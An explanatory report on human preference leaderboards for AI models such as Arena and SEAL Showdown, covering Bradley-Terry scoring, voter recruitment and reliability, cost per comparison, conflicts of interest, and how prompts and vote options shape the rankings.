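# Human preference leaderboards for AI models: paying for votes, choosing which models meet, and how far a rank can be trusted

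## What a human preference leaderboard is and how to read its scores

A human preference leaderboard ranks AI models by how often people prefer their answers. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction a user gives a model) without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the one they prefer. Each judgement is called a comparison, or a vote when a member of the public makes it. The leaderboard's operator gathers thousands or millions of comparisons across many pairs of models, then uses them to score the models and rank them from best to worst. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at UC Berkeley.

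According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor who cannot decide after one answer can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, or can press "tie" or "both are bad". It also reports that the operators filter out conversations that name a model or its maker, and that they ask for a choice between two answers, rather than a mark out of ten, because a crowd of strangers has no common grading standard. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

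Unlike preference leaderboards, most tests of AI models use a fixed list of questions and check the replies against an answer key. These tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. Chiang and colleagues give three reasons to supplement them. First, their questions are rarely open-ended, as real conversations are. Second, a fixed list can leak into the data used to train later models, so a high score may reflect memorization. Third, many complex tasks, such as writing a cover letter or a bedtime story, have no single right answer. Voting needs no answer key, and each visitor supplies a new question. However, a vote records only which answer one person preferred, and voters don't have to check whether that answer was true.

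### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMSYS, the research collective behind the site, published its first ranking after about a week of voting. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of 3 May, lists nine openly available models and 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B in first place. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had some 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on more than 50 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their later conference presentation gives over 1.5 million votes and more than 100 models.

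The site also expanded beyond text. In June 2024 LMSYS (2024) published a separate ranking for conversations that contain an image. That September the project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It took on outside investors under the name LMArena, and in November 2025 it opened Code Arena, where models build whole web applications. On 28 January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena because it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for "language model".

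By late November 2026, Arena's menu listed one ranking each for text, web search, vision (questions about images) and documents, two for web development, three for making or editing images and three for video. It also listed a group of agent leaderboards, which rank models that carry out long tasks with tools. These are a different kind of ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the main one as based on user behaviour, such as whether users download the files a model produces, as well as preference votes.

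Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in a mid-2026 letter, *$100M in eight months*, that the platform had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. Any single ranking is based on far fewer votes. Arena's text board had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026, its vision board had 694,202 votes on 102 models in March 2026, and its text-to-video board had 420,893 votes on 39 models in May 2026.

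### Public votes and hired raters

Arena uses open public voting, in which anyone can take part and visitors supply their own prompts. The other kind of human preference evaluation is the commissioned study, in which an organisation writes or selects the prompts in advance and recruited raters judge the answers. Often an outside company supplies the raters, which is called third-party annotation.

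Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and services, runs its image rankings much like a commissioned study. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the votes come from private evaluators whom the firm screens before they vote. The prompts come from a prepared set in English, which the firm refreshes every month and spreads evenly over ten uses (advertising, architecture, games and so on) and nine abilities (such as rendering text or human hands).

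The mixture of tasks behind a score depends on whether visitors write the prompts or the organiser prepares them. On Arena, visitors type whatever they like. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Stanford AIMS Lab's page on a set of 128,287 Arena comparisons, notes that prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another. A model can therefore get easier or harder prompts than its rivals, and only a large number of comparisons evens that out. With a prepared set, every model can answer the same prompts, which removes that source of luck, but the ranking then depends on the organiser's view of what mixture of tasks is sensible.

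Some leaderboards fall between the two. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that when Artificial Analysis first opened an image arena, the general public judged images made from prompts the firm supplied. On Design Arena, a public site for judging websites and other visual work, visitors write their own prompts, and each prompt starts a small tournament. According to the site's *Methodology*, four anonymous models answer the prompt, and the visitor judges up to five pairs to rank all four.

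### What a gap in score means

Nearly all these leaderboards turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each contestant a single positive number, its strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three times in four. Chiang and colleagues write the same model with the natural logarithm of each strength, ξ = ln(s). The chance then depends only on a difference:

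P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

Differences in ξ are small, awkward decimals, so leaderboards stretch the scale until it looks like a chess rating. Design Arena's rule is the usual one: score = 400 × log₁₀(strength). A constant added to every score changes nothing, since only gaps matter. In these units the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. Take a lead of 20 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.05; ten to the power of −0.05 is 0.891; and 1/1.891 is 0.529. The leader should win about 53 votes in 100. Arena's text board of 22 November 2026 offers real cases to set beside the formula:

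| Gap in points | Chance that the higher model wins | Models on the text board with that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | Claude Fable 5 (6th) and Claude Fable 5.2 (8th) |
| 20 | 52.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) and Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) |
| 91 | 62.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 400 | 90.9% | |

Only 34 points separate the first model from the fifteenth, so the first should win about 55% of their meetings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at a hundredth of the leader's price, should still win more than a third of its meetings with the leader. In the fit that LMSYS introduced in 2023, a tie counts as half a win for each side, so these percentages are not shares of outright wins. If 30 votes in 100 were ties, a 20-point lead would mean about 38 wins and 32 losses. Arena also uses the fit to separate out the effects of style, such as an answer's length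 and formatting, and the percentages then apply to answers that are alike in those respects.

Because the constant is arbitrary, a score means nothing on its own and can't be compared with a score from another leaderboard. Artificial Analysis sets one image model, FLUX.2 [dev], at exactly 1,000 and scores the rest relative to it. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 1,195 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in September 2026, and 1,422 in the art category of Arena's image leaderboard in late November. Gaps between models are more meaningful to compare, though they can also differ between leaderboards. GPT Image 2.5 Flare, a related OpenAI model, trailed Sunburst by 6 points on the first leaderboard and by 31 on the second.

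Scores from different months may not be comparable, even on the same leaderboard. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis scored both GPT Image 1.5 and a newcomer, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, at 1265. Its rankings were then still based on what it called blind user votes. In the September table, the two models scored 1105 and 1020. A new zero point would have lowered both scores equally, so it cannot explain the 85-point gap. HiDream's first score may have been unreliable because the model had only just joined, but the prompts had also changed by September, and apparently so had the voters.

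A published score normally comes with a margin of error, a 95% confidence interval that narrows as comparisons accumulate. Arena prints it after a plus-or-minus sign and adds a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the margins allow. On the vision board of March 2026, the model in 17th place had 1,446 votes, a score of 1227±16 and a rank spread of 6 to 28. The model in ninth place had 81,858 votes and a margin of only 6 points, but its rank spread was still 5 to 16, because even a precise score leaves the rank uncertain when many models are within a few points of each other.

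### Why Chatbot Arena gave up the running Elo score

Many leaderboards still label their scores "Elo", after the chess rating system, and Chatbot Arena did at first use that system. Elo and Bradley-Terry share the formula for the chance of winning. They differ in how they arrive at the scores. Elo works through the results one at a time and corrects both scores after each:

new score = old score + K × (actual result − expected result)

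The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning from the formula above, and K sets the size of the correction. Suppose K is 32 and two models, A and B, both start at 1000. A wins the first vote and moves to 1016, while B drops to 984. A is now the favourite, with an expected result of 0.546. When B wins the second vote, A loses 17.5 points and ends at 998.5, against 1001.5 for B. Each model has one win, but B leads by 3 points because its win came later.

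Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players because their skill changes over time, but a language model stays the same unless its developer changes it. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 reports that the site's Elo scores had fluctuated considerably. A small K, which limits how far each vote moves a score, would have steadied them, but new models would then have climbed too slowly. As a stopgap, LMSYS had shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and pooled the results, which gave stable scores but margins of error that were too wide.

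Then they switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the whole vote history at once to find the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. The order of the votes no longer matters, so the models in the two-vote example come out exactly equal. The ranking hardly changed, but the margins of error became more informative because they were now visibly wider for newcomers with few votes. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that the fit to all the data settles on a model's true strength, provided one exists, while the running score never does.

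### What the scores take for granted

The first of three assumptions behind every Bradley-Terry ranking is that one number is enough to describe a model's strength against all opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, whether or not they have ever met. But voters might favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of three scores can express. Strength can also vary with the task. When LMSYS opened its vision board in 2024, Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on text and about level with it on images. In such cases the fit still produces a score for each model, but that score is an average over whichever match-ups are in the pool.

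The second assumption is that conditions stay comparable across the whole pool. LMSYS had trouble with this as soon as it changed methods. It had been counting two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 as one model. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that means the March version should win 57 of every 100 votes between them. But the June version had replaced the March one on the site on 27 June, so the two had collected their votes in different periods. People may have preferred the older version, but it was also possible that the visitors or their prompts had changed over the summer, or that the older version had gained from never facing the models that arrived after July. LMSYS put the March version back online, and after about 1,000 new votes its win rates had held up. Three years later, Arena's text board still ranks the March version higher,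 at 307th to the June version's 318th.

Few models get a second run like that, and conditions keep changing. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. According to its changelog, the prompts there are longer and harder, and voters tend to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added terms to the fit to account for both biases.

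Finally, comparisons must link all the models, directly or through others. If one group of models had never been compared with the rest, an operator could add 100 points to every score in that group without changing the predicted result of any comparison that had taken place, so the votes could not determine the distance between the two groups. Arena's text board depends on very long chains of comparisons. All nine models from the first week of 2023 are still on it, with Vicuna in 393rd place and the other eight between 415th and 427th. Their order is the same as at the launch, except that two neighbours have swapped. Those nine were compared with each other directly, but StableLM, which was last then and still is, is very unlikely to have been compared with Gemini 4 Carbon. The distance between those two is based on a series of intermediate models that different visitors judged, on different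 prompts, over three and a half years.

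## Choosing the voters and estimating what their judgements cost

A leaderboard score averages the judgements of whoever voted, so the choice of voters affects the result. Operators can invite volunteers, use a general crowd, recruit a sample of people whose age and background they know, or hire professionals from the field the prompts come from.

### Volunteers

Arena's voters choose themselves. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, object that these voters are also anonymous, so nobody can say which population their preferences represent. All three work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies, so they have a commercial interest in making this objection. The objection is still fair, because a leaderboard can't show what older people prefer unless its operators know which voters are older.

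Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters come from Scale's own network of contributors, so the company knows their country, age, education and language. Contributors get a free chat app with the leading models, and the app sometimes asks them to compare two replies (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). They can always refuse. Gu, a product manager at Scale, calls participation "voluntary and unpaid" in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), and says contributors see the free access as a perk.

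Scale AI knows who these voters are, but they are not a cross-section of the public. Gu presents them as more representative than the hobbyists on other leaderboards. According to Scale's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), they are spread widely, with a third living in Asia and a quarter in North America, but their median age is 31, and nearly nine in ten have a college education or are getting one.

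Volunteers can also be specialists. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 comparisons of marketing insights and campaign ideas that models had written for 100 brands. Seven trade organisations forwarded the invitation, and the only reward was a personal ranking of the models after 15 judgements. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) appealed to Basque speakers and got 12,890 judgements from about 1,680 people in 14 days. Prizes for activity brought in more voters, but some of them clicked through as many comparisons as they could to win, and the team had to find and ban them.

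Volunteers on Showdown vote during their own conversations, which might reward different qualities than a deliberate test would. Scale AI tested this after its voters ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 surprisingly low. For the company's *SEAL Showdown* post on that model, annotators wrote prompts to bring out differences between GPT-5 and 12 other models, with 55 to 84 comparisons per opponent. Excluding ties, GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with each of 11 opponents, so the casual setting did not cause the low rank, at least for this model.

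### General crowds and recruited samples

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, reaches a much larger crowd by placing short tasks in mobile apps. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, used it to compare four image models, collecting more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. A session of up to three comparisons took about 12.5 seconds on average, which may be long enough to choose between two pictures but is too short to read two long answers.

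The authors, who work for Rapidata, write that their voters reflect the world population, but their own figures support this only roughly. Africans and Europeans were over-represented, Asians and North Americans were under-represented, and younger voters outnumbered older ones. They compared location only by continent, which would not show, for example, whether most voters came from a few countries.

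A recruited sample allows more control. For the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, filling quotas for 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then said which was better overall and on four narrower questions. The study paid participants £9 an hour, and the median task took about 15 minutes.

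Knowing who voted lets the researchers correct the sample afterwards. They fit an extended Bradley-Terry model in which each AI model has an overall strength plus a small adjustment for each group, so that a model can be stronger with people over 55, for example, than with people under 35. They then use post-stratification, which averages the adjustments using each group's share in the census instead of its share in the sample. This corrects only for the traits the researchers recorded. If young people who sign up for paid studies have different tastes from other young people, the census weights can't correct for the difference.

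### Experts, and how far they agree

Experts also disagree a good deal among themselves. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional designers to judge posters, logos and similar work from four image models. Five judged style and the other five judged how well the images followed the description. For every prompt, a designer compared each pair of the four images, and the researchers turned the six choices into a ranking.

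Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was about 0.19 for the designers' overall rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier dataset of user-interface designs, judged by 20 designers, with an alpha of 0.25. If raters choose between two designs and each side wins about half the time, an alpha of 0.25 means two designers agree on roughly 62 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

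Alpha may be low because raters are careless, because they share a weak preference that individual taste often overrides, or because they belong to camps that each have a consistent view. To distinguish these cases, Zhu and colleagues checked how similar the rankings were, how large the majorities were, and how often majority preferences formed a cycle (most prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). For all nine criteria, at least two of the three tests ruled out random answers. Designers agreed with each other about as much as people ranking kinds of sushi or rating films, but clearly less than people judging photo-style images. Judgements of typography and spatial accuracy had about twice as much shared signal as judgements of colour harmony.

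The same designers also graded each image for "hallucinations", meaning elements that did not follow from the prompt. One designer rated 3% of the images as major failures, and another rated 26% that way. Such differences in grading standards are why leaderboards collect choices instead of grades.

With only five designers per criterion, each supplies a fifth of the data, so one designer's unusual taste can greatly affect the results. Adding prompts would not fix this, so a study of this kind needs more designers if it is to represent designers in general.

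### How much ranks differ between groups

Differences in taste matter to a leaderboard if they change the models' ranking. Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. Among 28 models, the average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

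Some of this movement is chance, because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate and might swap places if the same people voted again. The 22 groups were similar in size (1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each), so chance should move ranks by similar amounts whichever way the sample is divided. Chance therefore probably explains no more than half of the age effect, though it could explain most of the other two.

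Showdown's results agree on age, but the evidence is weaker. Gu reports that Gemini ties for first with Claude and ChatGPT among voters over 50, and also in Africa and Oceania. Showdown lets models share a rank when their margins of error overlap, and small groups have wide margins, so more models tend to tie for first in those groups. Africa and Oceania account for 8.6% and 2.1% of Showdown's users, and people aged 55 and over account for 7.4%, so Gemini could have tied for first in these groups without being more popular there than elsewhere.

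In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat and colleagues report that American advertising professionals favoured OpenAI's o3, while those in Britain and Australia tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. Age and gender made no significant difference. But the best of the 16 models would beat the worst only 61% of the time, so a slight difference in taste, or luck, is enough to change the order.

Reliable rankings for small groups need a lot of data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines how often two groups favour different models in the same pair, and finds substantial disagreement in Arena's votes. HUMAINE had by then grown to 33 models, but the analysis had to use only 15 so that comparisons within each group would still link them all. The smallest ethnic group had only 1,392 comparisons across the 105 possible pairs, an average of at most about 13 per pair. With so few, two groups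 with identical tastes will often appear to favour different models when the pair is closely matched.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives every comparison the same weight, whether the rater thought hard or clicked at random. Since at least 2013, researchers have tried to estimate the raters' reliability along with the strengths of the things they rate. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a recent version, first released in October 2025. Each rater r has a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q the rater makes an informed choice, which follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and otherwise the rater tosses a coin:

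P(r prefers A to B) = q × s_A / (s_A + s_B) + (1 − q) × ½

If A has three times B's strength, a perfect rater prefers A 75% of the time. A rater with q = 0.6 prefers A 65% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5).

The method starts with guesses for the models' strengths and the raters' qualities, then improves them in turn. It first estimates the probability that each choice was informed. When the rater with q = 0.6 picks A, that probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or 69%. When the same rater picks B, it is 43%. The rater's new quality estimate is roughly the average of these probabilities across that rater's choices. The method then refits the models' strengths, weighting each choice by its probability of being informed, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

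Aczel and colleagues tested it on judgements of 28 image-compression models. Some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen, and others had not. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the raters and counted how often each method put the right model first, taking the official ranking from a 2024 compression contest as correct:

| Raters | Bradley-Terry without rater quality | Bradley-Terry with rater quality |
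|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| All together | 75.3% | 99.3% |

Modelling reliability helped greatly when the pool included poor raters, but the unscreened raters alone still did far worse than the screened ones under either method. It mainly helped identify the top model, and barely changed agreement with the reference ranking as a whole. On the HUMAINE data, it raised the share of resamples in which the right model came first from 97.4% to 98.5%.

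Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of ranking and rater assessment and paid for the compression study. They disclose both their employment and the funding. The method shows its largest gains in that study, so an independent test would be useful.

The method needs several comparisons from each rater, but about 60% of Showdown's voters have made three or fewer. It also scores raters by their agreement with the emerging consensus, so it can rate someone with unusual taste as careless. If older people prefer different models, as HUMAINE suggests, the method could discount careful older raters in a mostly young pool. An operator who wants to represent everyone has to model the groups as well, or use other evidence to remove careless raters.

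### What a comparison costs

For hired raters, the main cost follows from a short formula:

cost = screens × minutes per screen ÷ 60 × hourly pay × (1 + platform fee)

A screen is one prompt and the answers a rater compares. The platform fee is what the recruiting company charges on top of the raters' pay.

Suppose raters earn $20 an hour, the fee is 30% of their pay, and a screen with four answers takes 5 minutes. Then 3,000 screens take 250 hours and cost $6,500, of which $5,000 is pay. Four answers form six pairs, so ranking them without ties gives six comparisons. The study therefore yields up to 18,000 comparisons, at $0.36 each if there are no ties. If raters instead saw two answers at a time and took 3 minutes per screen, the same 18,000 comparisons would take 900 hours and cost $23,400, or $1.30 each.

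The saving is smaller than it looks because the six comparisons are not independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing new. The comparisons also share answers, so a model that writes one unusually poor answer loses three comparisons. The designers hired by Zhu and colleagues made their six choices separately, but the released data contain no circular triples, so the six choices held no more information than a single ranking. Random choices would have made one triple in four circular.

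To estimate the loss in a simple case, suppose the four models are equally good and all 24 possible orders are equally likely. Each model then wins 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its comparisons with equal probability, so its number of wins has a variance of 1.25. Three independent coin tosses would have a variance of 0.75. The ranking therefore has 1.67 times the variance, and its six comparisons give as much information as 3.6 independent ones. By that measure, the $6,500 study buys the equivalent of 10,800 independent comparisons at $0.60 each, still less than half the price of the two-answer design. But a fit that treats all 18,000 comparisons as independent will produce margins of error that are too narrow and should be about 29% wider.

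Asking more people about the same answers has a similar problem. Rapidata's 26 votes on each pair of images give a good idea of which image people prefer, but we learn less about the two models than we would from 26 votes on images from 26 different prompts.

Real pay rates differ widely from the assumed $20 an hour. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which used 3,603 raters in five countries, the labelling company set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, the four-answer example would cost between $9,100 and $29,250. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters* gives a rate of $50 to $100 an hour for the doctors, lawyers and PhDs whom Mercor recruits for AI developers.

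Hourly pay is a poor guide to the price of a comparison, however. Zhu and colleagues paid designers about $90 an hour for some 145 hours of work in total, and got 3,600 rankings, or 21,600 comparisons:

| Study | Hourly pay | Minutes per screen | Comparisons per screen | Pay per comparison, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, four answers | $20 | 5 | 6 | $0.28 |
| Assumed, two answers | $20 | 3 | 1 | $1.00 |
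| Zhu and colleagues, designers | $90 | 2.4 | 6 | $0.60 |
| Petrova and colleagues, general public | £9 | 15 | 1 | £2.25 |

The designers were paid at a much higher rate than the members of the public, but each of their comparisons cost less because an image takes seconds to judge, while a conversation takes a quarter of an hour. Each conversation, however, also produced answers to four further questions. For HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 conversations, pay alone would come to about £54,000. The number of comparisons a study needs depends on how small a gap between models it has to detect.

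### Who pays for free votes

Volunteers' votes also cost money to collect. Arena hosts the models and lets visitors use them for free, including some that normally require a subscription, in return for votes. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that Arena had no revenue in its first two and a half years. In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a detailed analysis of how models perform with its users, to AI developers and other companies. According to Sacra, customers pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use.

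Arena's business has grown quickly. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised $200 million from investors in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Investors and the developers who buy evaluations therefore fund the collection of votes that the public casts for free.

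Arena has a possible conflict of interest because it ranks the developers it sells to. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with Arena's founders Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the ranked companies as backers too, and raises the question of whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compromises the ranking. Even without any deal over ranks, Arena has a reason to keep its largest customers happy, because its income rises when developers run more tests.

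The founders call their answer "structural neutrality" and say that nobody can game Arena the way they might game a fixed test. In its October funding announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use and said it had begun to take on that role, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

Blind voting supports part of this answer, since voters can't favour a paying customer whose name they can't see. But it doesn't limit Arena's decisions about which models to list, how often each one appears and which unreleased versions to test. Selling data about voters' preferences also raises the worry that developers will use it to tune their models to the leaderboard. Scale AI has promised not to give outsiders the comparisons behind Showdown's rankings, and to hold back similar data for 60 days after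 collecting it.

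## Choosing the prompts and what the voter is shown and asked

After choosing the voters, an organiser has to decide which prompts to use, what to show voters on the screen and which votes they can cast. These decisions change what a comparison means, even when the models and voters stay the same.

### Visitors' own prompts or a prepared set

Visitors' own prompts are closer to real use. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,069 conversations between 11,650 people and models that can search the web. Users asked for a simple fact in only 19% of their prompts. In the rest, they wanted things like analysis, recommendations or practical guidance. The most widely used tests of such models, SimpleQA and BrowseComp, consist mainly of factual questions, which average 16 words in SimpleQA and 103 in BrowseComp. The visitors' prompts averaged 57 words and ranged from short,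 vague queries to long, detailed requests.

Visitors who write their own prompts judge the answers knowing what they meant. Someone who asks for a good laptop for a student may have an unstated budget in mind, and a stranger can't tell which answer fits it. Miroyan and colleagues consider it critical that the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

An operator that lets visitors write the prompts gives up control over them. Visitors repeat each other's prompts, write vague ones and ask text models for pictures. Arena limits how often it counts its most repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes. It also removes those picture requests, and since February 2026 it has filtered out vague prompts for image models. It has separate rankings for harder prompts, with about a third of all prompts in "Hard" and 5.5% in "Expert". Even on an open leaderboard, the operator partly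 determines the mix of prompts.

An organiser who prepares the prompts can fix their mixture in advance. In their marketing study, Bhat and colleagues spread the brands over 12 market categories, with at least eight brands in each. They asked the models for an insight of under 10 words, a campaign idea of under 50, and a "wild" idea of under 50. They balanced brands and tasks across the voters, which let them compare the models task by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first for wild ideas but did comparatively poorly on insights. The word limits also left little room for a model to win by writing more. But the voters were judging responses to briefs that someone else had written, for campaigns they didn't need.

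### Which answers the voter can give

The simplest form is a forced choice between two answers. Other forms record more, but each still loses something:

| Form | What it adds to a forced choice | What it still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | | Whether the voter saw any difference, and whether either answer was good enough |
| Choice with a tie | Cases where the voter saw no difference | Whether the tied answers were good or bad |
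| Choice with a tie and "both are bad" | Cases where neither answer was good enough | Which of two bad answers was better |
| Graded preference (slightly or much better) | A rough size for each lead | A common meaning of "much" |
| Best of four | Two extra comparisons per screen | The order of the three losers |
| Full ranking of four | Five extra comparisons per screen | How far apart the answers are |

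"Both are bad" differs from the other buttons because the voter compares the answers with a personal standard, as well as with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the decision with a simple formula. If q_A and q_B are the quality the voter sees in each answer, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts, the voter presses "both are bad" when

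max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose the two answers are worth 5 and 3. A voter who accepts anything above 4 picks the first, but a voter who accepts only answers above 6 rejects both, and the record doesn't show that the first was better.

These thresholds seem to rise over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that never changed. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% and rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The researchers controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, but their data had no prompt text, so subtler changes in what people asked could explain some of the rise. Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier than their judgments of whether either was acceptable.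 In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat.

Operators can divide ties in other ways. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, offered "both good" and "both bad" with no neutral option. Bhat and colleagues separated "too similar", which is a judgement about the answers, from "not sure", which may only mean the voter lacked an opinion. When Arena inserts a comparison into an ordinary chat, the visitor can skip it, and Arena counts only the votes that pick a winner. This makes close models look further apart. If A wins 36 comparisons in 100, loses 24 and the visitor skips 40, A has won 60% of the recorded votes. Counting the skipped comparisons as ties, each worth half a win, would lower that to 56%.

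Counting how strongly voters prefer an answer can reverse a result. Suppose voters find model A's answer slightly better than model B's in six comparisons and much worse in four. A plain vote puts A ahead by six to four, but if a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 3, B leads by 12 to 6. For a user who can't tolerate occasional bad failures, B is probably the better model. But the organiser has to choose the weights, and raters can disagree about what counts as a large difference, just as the designers disagreed about major failures.

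Asking raters for the best of several answers is quicker than asking for a full ranking. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, raters chose the best of four answers, producing the Community Alignment dataset. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, turned 10,964 of these choices into 32,891 pairwise comparisons, or about three per choice. Each comparison pairs the winner with a losing answer, so the raters' choices contain no direct evidence about which of the losing answers was better.

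Organisers may also want to know why someone preferred an answer, but asking for reasons first could change the choice. In the Indian voice study, voters therefore gave an overall preference after both clips had played, and saw six more detailed questions only after that preference was locked.

### Hiding which model wrote which answer

Blind voting keeps voters from favouring a famous name, but they can get around it by asking a model who made it. Arena uses a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?" and removes those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. When Arena ran video comparisons on the chat service Discord, several people could vote on the same pair, and the models' names appeared after the second vote. Arena counted only the votes cast before the names appeared. Frequent voters may still recognise a model by its usual phrases or layout, which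 a name filter cannot prevent.

Voters might also favour one side of the screen. Random left-right order gives each model both positions about equally often, so a general preference for the left doesn't help any one model. Not every site has the preference for the left that Arena corrects for in its inserted comparisons. On Compar:IA, the French government's public leaderboard, answer A won 49.94% of some 137,000 votes, according to Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*

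### Voices, videos, documents and code

People can judge short clips quickly and often agree about them. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), models wrote programs that animated a few dots to look like a moving figure, and the public voted on the animations. Two experts then judged 150 of the same comparisons without seeing the votes. They agreed with the public 84% to 89% of the time and with each other about 95% of the time.

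For video, the organiser has to decide whether only the person who wrote the prompt may vote. When Arena ran video comparisons on Discord, other members could also see the clips and vote, and Arena kept a separate ranking based only on the prompt writers' votes. In March 2026, after moving video to its own website, Arena limited voting to the prompt writers. Arena loses the extra votes on existing clips, but the remaining voters know what they asked for, and each new vote normally comes with a new pair of clips.

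In the same month, Arena added a ranking for questions about PDF files that visitors upload. Answers about documents take longer to judge. A voter needs some knowledge of a long contract to compare two summaries of it fairly, and the person who uploaded it is more likely to have that knowledge than a stranger.

Code is harder still to judge, because a program can look correct but fail when it runs. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public site where voters can run the programs before choosing. A voter asks for a program, two anonymous models write one each, and the site runs both in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. The voter can then click through the resulting web page, play the game or edit the code. The site shows the results only after both programs have finished running, so that a fast model can't win merely by appearing first.

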